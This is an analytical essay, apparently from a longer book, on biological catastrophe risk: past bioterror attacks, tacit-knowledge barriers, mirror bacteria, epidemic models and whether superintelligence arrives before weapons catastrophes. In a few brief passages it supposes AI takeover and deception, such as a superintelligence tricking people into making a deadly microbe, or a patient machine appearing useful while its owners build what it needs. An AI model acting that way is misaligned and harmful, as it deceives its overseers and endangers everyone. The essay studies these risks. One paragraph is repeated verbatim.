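Terrorists have done much less damage with pathogens than accidents have. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and several years in which the police mostly left it alone. It released anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, but the strain was a harmless one meant for vaccines, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. The cult had more success with nerve agents, which do not have to be kept alive. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands. The toll would probably have been higher if the sarin had been purer and the cult had had a better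 way of spreading it.

In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations. Eleven people developed the inhaled form of the disease and five died, according to *The Biosafety Research Road Map*. The victims did not infect anyone else, and doctors gave antibiotics to thousands of people who might have breathed in spores. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory, who died before the case could go to trial. If the FBI was right, one insider killed people with anthrax, which Aum's whole organisation had failed to do.

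### Whether skill is the real barrier

When the physician Amesh Adalja gave talks on how easily terrorists could make biological weapons, someone almost always asked why no large attack had happened. Adalja says in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (2015) that his answers never satisfied him. He found a better one in a book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University.

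Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), drew on archives and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. She concluded that bioweapons programmes are slow and expensive, and rarely achieve what their sponsors expect, however much they spend. Living organisms behave unpredictably because they react to small differences in how people handle them. Working with them takes *tacit knowledge*, which people acquire by working alongside someone who already has it. A microbiologist following a published paper may therefore still need several attempts to get the procedure to work.

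In an earlier article with the same title, Ouagrham-Gormley argues that bad management and poor communication held back small programmes, including Aum's, as well as large ones. Secrecy made this worse. A covert group has to keep its members apart, so a person who is stuck may never meet the colleague who has solved the problem, and nobody can ask an outside expert without arousing suspicion.

In 2002, researchers in New York State built poliovirus from DNA they had ordered by post. Kathleen Vogel, whose work on tacit knowledge Adalja also credits, re-examined the experiment and found that it relied on craft skills that even experienced people struggled to reproduce. The experiment had frightened many people, and commentators had taken it as proof that anyone who could order the DNA could make a virus.

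This evidence is good, but all of it describes the past. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a favourable summary of the book, rejects the idea that biological weapons are trivially easy to develop, but only "given current technology". Scientists publish most of what they learn, and techniques that once took years of practice often become routine. Laboratories can also now buy as a service much of what they once had to master themselves. In a passage that Thorstad quotes, Ord writes that the cost of reading a genome has fallen by a factor of 10,000 since 2007. The cost of writing DNA has fallen more slowly, from several dollars a letter in the early 2000s to less than ten cents.

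A calculation with invented figures shows why a barrier of this kind might fall quickly. Suppose a project has ten difficult stages and a group has an even chance of getting through each. Its chance of completing all ten is about one in 1,000. If better tools and services raise the chance at each stage to 80 per cent, the overall chance rises about a hundredfold, to one in nine. But suppose one stage is much harder, with a one-in-100 chance of success, and the tools don't help with it. Then even with an 80 per cent chance at each of the other nine, the overall chance is only about one in 750. So evidence that many stages have become easier doesn't show that the whole project has, without evidence about the hardest stage too.

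Commercial services can also make an attack harder, because they involve an outsider who may become suspicious. Firms that make DNA to order often check what customers ask for. Ord puts the share of orders checked at about 80 per cent, a figure Thorstad accepts, but a determined person would look for a supplier that doesn't check.

The old programmes' failure to build a good battlefield weapon is weaker evidence about the danger of a pandemic than about the danger of a biological war. The specialist whom Thorstad quotes judged Soviet weapons by whether they would have changed the outcome of a battle. Generals want a weapon that acts quickly and spares their own troops, and a disease that spreads on its own is badly suited to that. The failure is still some evidence about pandemics, because anyone who works with living things faces the same difficulties in growing and handling them.

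Outsiders probably haven't carried out large attacks mainly because they lack the skill. The need for skill gives little protection against trained people who turn malicious, as the FBI's account of the anthrax letters suggests, and none against trained people who make a mistake. There are far fewer capable actors than the 180,000 published geneticists counted in Sotos's model, but their number is growing, and those who are already capable have access to laboratories.

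### The warning about mirror bacteria

The most severe biological danger that scientists have seriously proposed is mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many of the molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. In a mirror bacterium, every such molecule would be reversed. Existing life cannot evolve into a mirror bacterium, because all these molecules would have to reverse at once, but a laboratory might one day build one.

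In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. The 38 signatories included two Nobel laureates and several people who had hoped to create such an organism. Most of them were sceptical of the danger at first. They changed their minds because immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and might respond weakly or not at all to reversed ones. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would probably also struggle to attack mirror bacteria. The signatories could not rule out a strain that spread through many ecosystems and fatally infected "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans".

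The signatories also saw little to gain from making a mirror organism. Mirror-image molecules are promising as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without the organism. The signatories wanted work on the molecules to continue and work towards the organism to stop. They judged that nobody would be able to make one for at least a decade. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found two American public grants from 2019, together worth nearly $4 million, for research that aimed at mirror cells.

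Some specialists think the danger is overstated, and a disaster that nobody can rule out may still be unlikely. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* quotes Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist who expects mirror bacteria to compete badly with natural ones and survive poorly. An immunologist told AAI (2025), the American Association of Immunologists, that the report included too little on how the immune system might adapt and how many existing drugs might help. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who builds mirror-image molecules, told Chemistry World's *Pause work on ‘mirror life’, recommends panel of international experts* that he supported caution but doubted that anyone could make a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future.

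A two-day workshop in Washington in September 2025 did not settle these disagreements. *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the National Academies' record of the workshop, lists basic open questions, such as how quickly an immune system would respond and whether mirror organisms could survive outdoors. Participants said that much of the evidence needed to assess the threat was missing. The most direct way to get it would be to make a mirror organism and observe it, which researchers are trying to avoid. They can gather some of the evidence safely by testing how immune systems react to mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce.

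Official bodies have nonetheless moved fairly quickly:

- In 2025 Germany's biosafety commission examined the analysis independently and supported it, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).
- Participants at a biotechnology conference at Asilomar, California, the same year signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* also reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium, while Britain's main research funder merely added the subject to its guidance on misuse.
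- WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) appeared in February and accepts that the harm could be catastrophic.
- The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, published in March 2026, calls the risks "extraordinarily high" and proposes a global forum to agree on red lines.
- In July 2026 the US government included mirror organisms, in a footnote, among the research it will no longer fund.

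None of this is a binding global ban, as The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* points out, and restrictions on public money do not stop private laboratories. Scientists also disagree about which steps towards a mirror organism should be prohibited, because the earlier ones have medical uses. Meanwhile, in 2026 a team at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell of ordinary handedness that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The cell is neither mirror life nor fully alive, but it makes a mirror organism look less remote, and some people expect AI to bring one sooner.

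Mirror bacteria would fit Bostrom's Type-0 vulnerability, an invention with a hidden flaw, but some of the people who might have pursued them noticed the flaw first. This supports Ord's view that humanity can learn foresight, though it was an easy case because hardly anyone stood to make money from mirror bacteria and no government needed them. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, worry that this could change if states came to suspect one another. They advise the United States to work openly with China and to commit to never developing mirror life, even if it thinks somebody else is trying.

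### What would have to be true

Someone could cause a pandemic that kills millions by releasing a virus about as contagious and deadly as the influenza of 1918 or Covid-19, if few people were immune to it and it crossed borders before health workers contained it. Health workers can sometimes stop an outbreak early. In 2003 they stopped SARS, a relative of Covid-19, after fewer than 800 deaths.

Civilisational devastation is much harder to bring about. A standard textbook model of epidemics gives a rough idea of how much harder. If everyone starts out susceptible, people mix at random and nobody changes their behaviour, then the share of the population that eventually catches the disease, *z*, satisfies

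*z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*),

where *R* is the number of people whom each case infects at the start. Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity is reached when *z* times the fatality rate is 0.15.

| People infected by each early case (*R*) | Share of humanity infected | Fatality rate needed to kill 15% of humanity | People never infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 58% | 26% | 3.3 billion |
| 2 | 80% | 19% | 1.6 billion |
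| 3 | 94% | 16% | 480 million |

Covid-19 infected most of humanity but killed well under 1 per cent of the people who caught it. Even a disease that infected nearly everyone would have to be at least sixteen times as deadly to reach the threshold. Such a disease is possible, since smallpox killed about three in ten of the people who caught it, though the world now has a vaccine for it. But the model also assumes that people would carry on as normal while a fifth of the sick died, and they would not. Thorstad cites a finding that restrictions in Wuhan and the surrounding province may have cut Covid-19 cases there by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020.

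Fear can also add to the death toll. If the people who run power stations, water systems and food deliveries stayed at home for months, many who never caught the disease would die, so a disease with a lower fatality rate might be enough to cause a catastrophe, though nobody knows how much lower. World output fell by only about 3 per cent in 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, and recovered the following year. That is reassuring, but workers who would accept a 1 per cent risk of death might refuse a 20 per cent one. To be devastating, a disease would therefore have to be either far deadlier than Covid-19 and spread faster than people could react, or milder but still able to break the systems people depend on.

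The last column of the table matters most for extinction. Even at an *R* of 3, hundreds of millions of people would escape infection, and some of those infected would survive. To cause extinction, the disease would have to reach remote islands and closed communities and kill practically everyone it infected, unless the survivors were too few or too scattered to recover, or something destroyed what they live on. Mirror bacteria get so much attention partly because they might stay in the environment and attack crops and animals as well as people. Even so, the 2024 warning did not claim that they would kill everyone.

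Nobody is publicly known to have an agent that meets the conditions for devastation, let alone extinction. An accident or attack that kills millions is more plausible, because the 1977 flu pandemic may have come close to being one.

### Whether attack or defence gains more

An attacker has to succeed only once, with a single agent he chooses, while defenders have to protect billions of people against agents they have not seen. Progress in biology seems to increase the attacker's advantage, because he can use a discovery as soon as he knows how, but defenders still have to test a vaccine, manufacture it and give it to people.

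Defences have also become much better. The first people received an approved Covid-19 vaccine within a year of the virus's genome being published, sooner than many experts had expected. An international coalition of vaccine funders now aims for 100 days. Laboratories can read all the genetic material in a sample of sewage or airport air, so they could notice an unfamiliar microbe spreading before doctors knew what to test for.

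If cases double every week, detecting an outbreak three weeks sooner means facing an eighth as many cases. But even if a vaccine were developed in 100 days, cases could double about 14 times in that period, enough to turn ten cases into more than 160,000, and making and delivering the doses would take longer still. Other measures would therefore be needed to slow the spread in the meantime.

Protective equipment and clean air can do that without anyone having to identify the microbe. An outbreak shrinks once each case infects fewer than one other person on average, and the effects of separate measures multiply. If each case would normally infect three people, and better ventilation halves transmission and good masks halve it again, each case infects an average of 0.75 people. Filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps work on both natural and engineered microbes, and an attacker gains nothing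 from studying them. They also reduce ordinary colds and flu, so the money isn't wasted if no attack comes.

These defences favour the defender because they do not require guessing what the attacker will choose, but they work only if they have been installed. An attacker needs one laboratory, while cleaning the air means refitting schools, offices and hospitals in every country, and governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic after Covid-19. Progress in biology alone therefore probably helps attackers first when it comes to contagious human diseases, and whether defence catches up depends more on spending than on discovery.

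Countermeasures would be much less effective against mirror bacteria, if the warning about them is right. WHO expects that few existing antibiotics would work and that protecting every affected species would probably be impossible. Masks, for example, would not protect crops. Kalra and colleagues treat countermeasures as a limited fallback, because containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. Almost the only useful defence is to persuade the few laboratories capable of creating mirror bacteria not to try.

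## The view that AI would come before a weapons catastrophe

Some people think AI will have settled humanity's fate before weapons that could devastate civilisation are common.

The argument for this view has three premises. Without help from AI, it will be decades or even generations before many people have access to weapons able to end civilisation. Superintelligence will arrive sooner than that. Once it exists, it will either destroy humanity or bring the other dangers under control. If all three are true, a weapon in human hands will probably not end civilisation.

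This view is compatible with the older argument about power and wisdom. Someone can believe both that weapons would eventually destroy civilisation and that AI will arrive before they can.

### Alexander's two figures

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander made a short version of the argument in 2023, at the end of a review of a debate about pausing AI. He expected that if humanity never built advanced AI, its future would be "short and grim", most likely because people would kill themselves with synthetic biology. If that didn't happen, he expected stagnation, authoritarian rule and falling birth rates to wear civilisation down. He didn't worry much about any of this because he thought these problems would take a few generations to become critical and that technology would "flip the gameboard well before then".

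Alexander estimated about a 20 per cent chance that AI destroys the world, and a more than 50 per cent chance that a world without AI ends up "dead or careening towards Venezuela" within a century. The second figure includes lasting decline as well as death, and he didn't say how much of it came from weapons. One reader checked the links he gave as evidence of social decline and found that they hardly supported it, but this objection doesn't apply to what he said about synthetic biology. He didn't derive either figure, so they are best read as showing how worried he was.

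He also denied that 20 per cent being less than 50 per cent was a reason to hurry. He thought short, well-designed pauses could make AI much safer, and he doubted that anyone could delay AI for very long. A forecasting tool he used gave 2040 as the date for transformative AI. When he changed the settings to severely limit everyone's computing power, the latest date he could get was 2070.

### Yampolskiy on a danger a century away

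Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, applies the argument to climate change. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he recalled telling a climate conference that they should set their priorities accordingly if the planet would take a hundred years to boil them alive and superintelligence would come in two or three. He argued that superintelligence would either solve the climate problem easily or leave nobody to worry about it. The host, Nate Hagens, called this "Dr. Strangelove logic".

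The argument is weaker for weapons than for the climate. Warming builds up slowly and fairly predictably, so a harm expected in a hundred years will not happen next year. A war or an engineered plague could start at any time. If weapons catastrophes came at a steady rate, averaging one every hundred years, the chance of one in the next three years would be about 3 per cent.

Yampolskiy's dates are also unusually early. He first told Hagens that the leading companies would probably reach superintelligence in 2027. When Hagens asked again, Yampolskiy said that AI systems might start improving themselves around then, and that he didn't know how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

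People often quote his estimate that AI has a more than 99 per cent chance of causing human extinction. He told Hagens that the number applies only if somebody builds general superintelligence. He also said it reflects his belief that controlling such a system for ever is as impossible as perpetual motion. He wants a permanent ban on building one but would keep narrow tools, such as systems that predict how proteins fold.

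In Info-Tech Research Group's *Our Guest Roman Yampolskiy Discusses*, Yampolskiy says that AI is a tool for now, and that malicious people might use it to create a new virus and kill many people, though perhaps not everyone. Once AI systems act as agents, he regards the AI itself as the adversary. Asked on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*) how AI might kill everyone, he listed nanotechnology, synthetic biology and nuclear weapons as the standard answers, but thought a superintelligence would come up with something completely new.

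### Yudkowsky on the better order

In his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) considered whether AI should come first, which is a separate question from whether it will. His example of a dangerous technology was molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building things atom by atom, perhaps with machines that copy themselves.

Others hoped to develop shields against such machines before anyone made weapons out of them. Yudkowsky thought this would be very hard, because a weapon usually takes less sophistication than a defence against it. Guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, and people used smallpox in war before there was a vaccine. He therefore wanted nanotechnology to come after *Friendly AI*, his name for an AI that reliably remains good for humanity. Friendly AI could help people deal with nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would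 not help make an AI friendly, and the enormous computers it made possible might help somebody build a dangerous one. His joke about Moore's Law of Mad Science comes from this passage, where he complains that more computing power lets less capable people build an AI without helping them make it safe.

Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the arrival of AI and an 80 per cent chance of surviving nanotechnology, and that a Friendly AI would make nanotechnology safe. If AI comes first, as Yudkowsky preferred, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving both. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity must survive each unaided, and its chance falls to 64 per cent. But if AI's coming first left people less prepared for it, and cut their chance of surviving it to 60 per cent, the other order would be slightly better. Yudkowsky stated his preference with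 "all else being equal", but preparation time is seldom equal. He has since become so pessimistic about making AI friendly that he wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

The same chapter supports the premise that superintelligence would settle the outcome. Yudkowsky describes a *first-mover effect*, in which the future depends mainly on the nature of the first mind to cross some threshold of intelligence. This requires that the first AI to cross it could wipe out humanity if unfriendly, and could prevent any later AI from doing so if friendly.

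One such threshold works like the critical mass in a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, a single improvement sets off a chain of about 1,700 before dying out. If each leads to 1.0006, the chain can continue until something else stops it. An AI just over the threshold might therefore pull far ahead of one just under it, even though the two had been almost equal shortly before. Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps of this sort were more likely than not, but admitted he had no confirmed theory for calculating the odds.

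Yudkowsky didn't think humanity would be safe without AI. For a species to have an even chance of lasting a million years, its average risk of destruction has to be below about one in 1.4 million a year. He saw no prospect of human institutions keeping the risk that low, and concluded that the choice was "becoming smarter or becoming extinct".

### The chance that weapons come first

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the rates. Let *w* be the chance each year that a weapons catastrophe ends civilisation, and *a* the chance each year that superintelligence arrives, as long as neither has happened yet. If both stay constant, the chance that weapons come first is roughly

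*w* / (*w* + *a*).

If a fraction *d* of AI transitions are disasters, the chance that AI is the disaster is

*d* × *a* / (*w* + *a*).

Suppose *w* is 0.1 per cent and *a* is 5 per cent, so that in any given year an AI transition is fifty times as likely as a weapons catastrophe. The weapons catastrophe then comes first in one case out of 51. In the table, one AI transition in five is a disaster, as Alexander guessed, and the other four permanently end the danger from weapons.

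| AI transition, chance per year | Weapons catastrophe, chance per year | Weapons come first | AI is the disaster | AI ends the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 2% | 20% | 78% |
| 5% | 1% | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9% | 18% | 73% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | 10% | 40% |

The top row is close to what proponents of this argument have in mind. If AI systems raise the weapons rate tenfold before superintelligence arrives, the two causes become equally likely. If superintelligence also takes longer to arrive, weapons become five times as likely as AI to be the cause. AI is the more likely cause only when *d* × *a* is greater than *w*.

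The chance that a weapons catastrophe comes first does not depend on how likely AI is to be a disaster. If the chance of an AI disaster were Yampolskiy's 99 per cent instead of 20 per cent, AI would be the disaster in 97 per cent of the cases in the top row, and weapons would still come first in 2 per cent. Alexander and Yampolskiy can therefore agree that AI will come before a weapons catastrophe while disagreeing almost completely about whether humanity will survive AI.

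A constant weapons rate doesn't fit Alexander's view, because he expects the danger to come late. Suppose that his 50 per cent over a century came entirely from weapons. If the risk were spread evenly, the rate would be about 0.7 per cent a year, and with *a* at 5 per cent, weapons would come first in 12 per cent of cases. If the rate were instead 0.1 per cent a year for fifty years and 1.3 per cent for the next fifty, the total risk over the century would be the same, but weapons would come first in only about 3 per cent of cases, because AI would arrive within the first fifty years more than nine times out of ten.

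The formula also treats the two events as unconnected. Hagens asked Yampolskiy about speculation that a country falling behind might attack to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence. Yampolskiy thought this could happen between the United States and China, but he didn't expect it from Russia, which he said lacked the resources. If he is right, the weapons rate could peak just before AI arrives.

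### What forecasters expect

Ord thinks AI is more likely to cause an existential catastrophe over the next century than engineered pandemics, nuclear war or climate change. He puts the risk at one in ten for AI, one in 30 for engineered pandemics, and one in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. In 2024 he said that none of these figures had changed much, though he thought the nuclear risk had risen and the climate risk had fallen.

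However, he doesn't treat the danger from weapons as negligible. His one in 30 is meant to take everything into account, including the possibility that AI arrives first and removes the danger. Someone who accepted that figure and was sure that superintelligence would settle everything by 2035 would have to fit the whole risk into nine years, at nearly 0.4 per cent a year. That is about eleven times the annual rate if the risk were spread over a century.

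Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated the risk of catastrophe and of extinction. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, slightly below Bostrom's threshold for devastation. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The table shows the median estimates up to 2100. The specialists are people who work on the risk in question.

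| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, specialists | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Specialists thought AI was only slightly more likely than the two kinds of weapon combined to kill a tenth of humanity, but about twice as likely to cause extinction. These forecasts therefore support the claim that AI would be the cause much more strongly for extinction than for the death of a tenth of humanity.

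Results on the tournament's early questions suggest that participants underestimated the speed of AI progress. For example, the median superforecaster expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, in 2035, and the median specialist expected it in 2030. It happened in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 per cent chance and specialists 8.6 per cent. This counts in favour of earlier dates for superintelligence, but it isn't evidence that it would be dangerous.

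Forecasts made in 2026 still differ widely. In July, Metaculus forecasters expected the first general AI system in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives medians of 2050 for its experts and 2047 for its superforecasters, assuming such a system arrives before 2100. The report's definition requires the AI to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, but an AI that met this standard would not necessarily be a superintelligence, so these dates may be too early for the transition that matters here.

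If the forecasts are taken as dates for superintelligence anyway, a median of 2032 implies a chance of about 11 per cent a year, and a median of 2050 about 3 per cent. If the annual chance of a weapons catastrophe is 0.1 per cent, the catastrophe comes first in about 1 per cent of cases with the 2032 median and 3 per cent with the 2050 median. If the annual chance is 1 per cent, those figures rise to 8 and 26 per cent. The result therefore depends less on which forecast is right than on whether the annual chance of a weapons catastrophe is nearer to 0.1 or 1 per cent, which is much harder to find out.

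### Disasters in the meantime

The argument applies to catastrophes that are rare enough for AI to arrive before them. If each year there were a 2 per cent chance of an attack or accident that killed a million people, and a 5 per cent chance that superintelligence arrived, the chance of at least one such disaster before superintelligence would be 29 per cent. Someone who is confident that AI will arrive before anything ends civilisation therefore still has good reason to want better vaccines and safer laboratories.

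The argument's claim about waiting for weapons to spread also doesn't fit nuclear war, which could happen this year. The chance that AI comes before such a war depends on how low the yearly risk is, and superforecasters' estimate of 4 per cent suggests they don't consider it very low.

A disaster could also devastate civilisation without stopping AI for good. If 15 per cent of humanity died, the survivors would probably still have universities, power stations and most of what people had written about AI. They might build superintelligence a few decades late, in a poorer and more frightened world. Weapons and AI would then both have shaped the future, and people could no longer judge which mattered more by which came first.

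### If AI stalls

Hagens suggested that shortages of energy, metals, water or money might stop AI progress for a while. Yampolskiy agreed that resources are finite, but thought AI was too close to human level for shortages to stop it from getting there, especially as the cost of running it was falling quickly. His reply is reasonable for human-level AI but less convincing for superintelligence, which might need much more of these resources.

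Governments could also stop AI development. Yampolskiy himself proposes a permanent ban on general superintelligence. If the ban succeeded, his timing argument would be false, because the slower dangers would have unlimited time to develop.

Much of the remaining danger from weapons comes from the fairly small chance that AI is delayed for a long time. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that a general AI existed. Suppose, then, that there is a one-in-five chance that superintelligence doesn't arrive this century, and that otherwise it has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year. If the annual chance of a weapons catastrophe is 0.1 per cent, the chance of one before 2100 is about 3 per cent, and if the annual chance is 1 per cent, it is about 24 per cent. In both cases, nearly half the danger comes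 from the possibility that superintelligence doesn't arrive this century.

### If superintelligence does not settle everything

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives reasons to doubt the table's assumption that every good AI transition ends the danger from weapons. The risks it lists include takeover by AI, takeover by whoever controls superintelligence, and new dangers from bioweapons, drone swarms, nanotechnology and inventions nobody has thought of yet. A takeover by people would still count as AI settling the outcome, though badly, but new weapons would leave it unsettled, because an AI that obeyed its owners might help them design better weapons to use against each other.

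Suppose that a quarter of the good transitions in the table's top row leave the danger from weapons in place. If that danger stays at 0.1 per cent a year, a further century adds about 2 percentage points to the total for weapons, bringing the total to 4 per cent. If the new technologies raise the danger to 1 per cent a year, the total is about 14 per cent, most of it from the period after superintelligence.

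Yudkowsky considered an extreme case of this, in which a single AI might be able to destroy humanity despite the efforts of friendly ones, while no AI was powerful enough to stop people from building more. He compared building one AI after another in this situation to dealing cards from a deck, which must eventually produce the ace of clubs. He thought such a balance of abilities was unlikely. In milder versions, several states have superintelligences of similar strength and each can deter the others, much as nuclear powers do now. How likely this is depends on whether the first developer gets far enough ahead to control the rest.

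Events since 2008 provide mixed evidence about such a lead. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI solves protein folding three days before its rival, reaches nanotechnology six hours before it, and can then shut down the rival's work. DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins without giving its owner anything like that power. But AlphaFold does only one job, and Yudkowsky was imagining a general intelligence that could decide what to do with the result. Several companies building general systems have also stayed close to one another in progress. That makes an overwhelming lead look less likely for now, though there would be little warning before somebody crossed a threshold like the one in his chain-reaction example.

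## The view that AI adds to the danger from weapons

If no AI gets far enough ahead of its rivals to take control, the world's weapons will still exist after superintelligence arrives, and people may use AI to make them more dangerous. But John Sotos, whose model estimates how long civilisation could last once many people can end it, argued in 2021 that superintelligence hardly matters, because people with biotechnology are already so dangerous that superintelligence could add very little to the danger.

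### Intelligence and the means to do harm

Sotos begins with the point that a superintelligence cut off from the world would be harmless, however hostile it was. It would be like the patients doctors call "locked-in", who are conscious but can't move or speak. To do harm, it would need what he calls a *peripheral system*, such as a nuclear arsenal, a laboratory or a way of talking to people. He includes talking because words have helped to start every war.

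Something doesn't have to be brilliant to be deadly, and an asteroid can be deadly with no mind behind it. Stalin did not have superhuman intelligence, but his security services killed about a million people in 1937 and 1938. With the same intelligence, he could not have done that in Switzerland.

Sotos uses *savant* to mean software that greatly exceeds human performance in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts how proteins fold. He argues that software with extraordinary skill in biotechnology must exist before a superintelligence does, because a superintelligence has to excel in virtually every domain, including biotechnology. Bostrom described a superintelligence that designs a deadly microbe and tricks people into making it. Sotos finds the story consistent but expects malicious people with savant software to create such a microbe sooner.

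He thinks savants would help such people by narrowing the search. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory predicted in 24 hours how well a billion compounds would bind to the virus's proteins, leaving researchers with far fewer possible drugs to test. Someone looking for a weapon also faces an enormous number of possibilities, nearly all of them useless.

The claim that savants must come first is a little too strong. The definition implies only that skill in biotechnology can't arrive later than superintelligence, and both could arrive in the same system. A savant also has to be usable by people who want to do harm. The journalist who wrote Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) has a doctorate in neuroscience but soon got lost in the public database of AlphaFold, the protein-structure program. However, Richard Moulange,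 a researcher at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience whom the article quotes, expects that within a few years AI agents will run such specialised tools for people and explain the results in ordinary language. Such software would be more general than a savant and still far short of superintelligence, so it would fit Sotos's main claim that people with software come first.

Such software would be more general than a savant but still far short of superintelligence, so it would fit Sotos's main claim that people with software come first.

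### One more actor among many

Sotos then treats a new superintelligence as one more actor able to end civilisation. In his formula the median lifetime is about 0.7 / (*E* × *P*), where *E* is the number of capable actors and *P* is each one's annual chance of ending civilisation. Adding one actor with the same *P* shortens the median by about

0.7 / (*E* × (*E* + 1) × *P*).

With 3,000 capable biologists and a *P* of one in a million, the loss is 28 days out of 231 years. With 30,000 biologists, the loss is less than seven hours, because a tenfold increase in their number, *E*, makes it a hundred times smaller.

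This result follows from the assumption that a superintelligence is no more dangerous than a biologist, so Sotos also tries higher values. A superintelligence a hundred times as dangerous would count as a hundred extra biologists. He calls this "hardly a newsworthy event", though by his formula it would shorten civilisation's lifespan by about seven and a half years.

In a 2008 survey, researchers put the chance that superintelligence would kill a billion people before 2100 at 5 per cent. His most pessimistic assumption changes this to a 5 per cent chance every year that superintelligence ends civilisation, which makes it as dangerous as 50,000 biologists. He doesn't calculate the effect on the median lifetime, but it can be calculated from his formula.

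| Capable biologists | Median lifetime without superintelligence | Time lost if it is as dangerous as one biologist | Median lifetime if its *P* is 5% a year | Its share of the total hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 231 years | 28 days | 13 years | 94% |
| 30,000 | 23 years | 7 hours | 9 years | 63% |
| 180,000 | 3.8 years | 11 minutes | 3 years | 22% |

With 3,000 biologists, the superintelligence cuts the median from 231 years to 13 and accounts for nearly all the danger. The biologists add more danger than the superintelligence only if there are more than 50,000 of them. Sotos thinks a world with that many capable people is closer and more likely than software that tries to kill everyone. But the difficulty of making biological weapons, and civilisation's survival so far, suggest that far fewer people have the ability today.

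A rate of 5 per cent a year is high. If the survey's 5 per cent were spread evenly over the 92 years to 2100, it would be about 0.06 per cent a year, and the median with 3,000 biologists would fall only to 195 years. The rate once a superintelligence existed would have to be higher than that, because the survey's figure also allowed for the chance that nobody builds one. People mainly disagree about how much higher, which the formula doesn't determine.

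The assumption of equal *P* also distorts Sotos's comparison between weapons. He argues that the greatest risk comes from the weapon that the most people can use, and he counts only two people who could start a civilisation-ending nuclear war. If each of them had a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting one each year, together they would pose as much risk as 2,000 biologists.

Sotos has another argument that doesn't assume equal *P*. If biologists already had a 99 per cent chance of ending civilisation within 20 years, a superintelligence could add at most one percentage point. That is true, but either danger will look small if it is counted second. Suppose that biotechnology and superintelligence each had a 90 per cent chance of ending civilisation, independently of each other. The combined risk would be 99 per cent, so each would add only nine percentage points to the risk from the other,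 and eliminating either one would still leave a risk of 90 per cent. Sotos also suggests that advances in computing could reduce the threat from superintelligence by making biotechnology more dangerous. Superintelligence would then add less risk, but the total risk would not fall.

### Why a superintelligence might not be like one more biologist

A superintelligence might invent new means of destruction, while a biologist has to use those that exist. Sotos acknowledges this, but replies that a superintelligence would not need to invent any if people had left existing weapons unguarded. However, he proposes guarding those weapons, which would give a hostile superintelligence a reason to invent something else.

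He also points out that a weapon still has to be built after it is invented. If a plan required transmitters every thousand feet around the world, even the most brilliant machine would have to wait for them to be built, and people could use the delay to stop it. This is a good reason not to despair, but the delay helps only if people realise what is happening. A patient machine could seem useful for years while its owners built what it needed.

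Powerful AI could also be many actors rather than one. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagines it as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. If a million copies each had an independent one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, the chance that at least one did so in a given year would be 63 per cent. Amodei notes that AI systems share training methods and may fail in the same way, so the chances probably wouldn't be independent. Shared faults would make the yearly chance of a failure lower than 63 per cent, but many copies might then fail together and combine their efforts.

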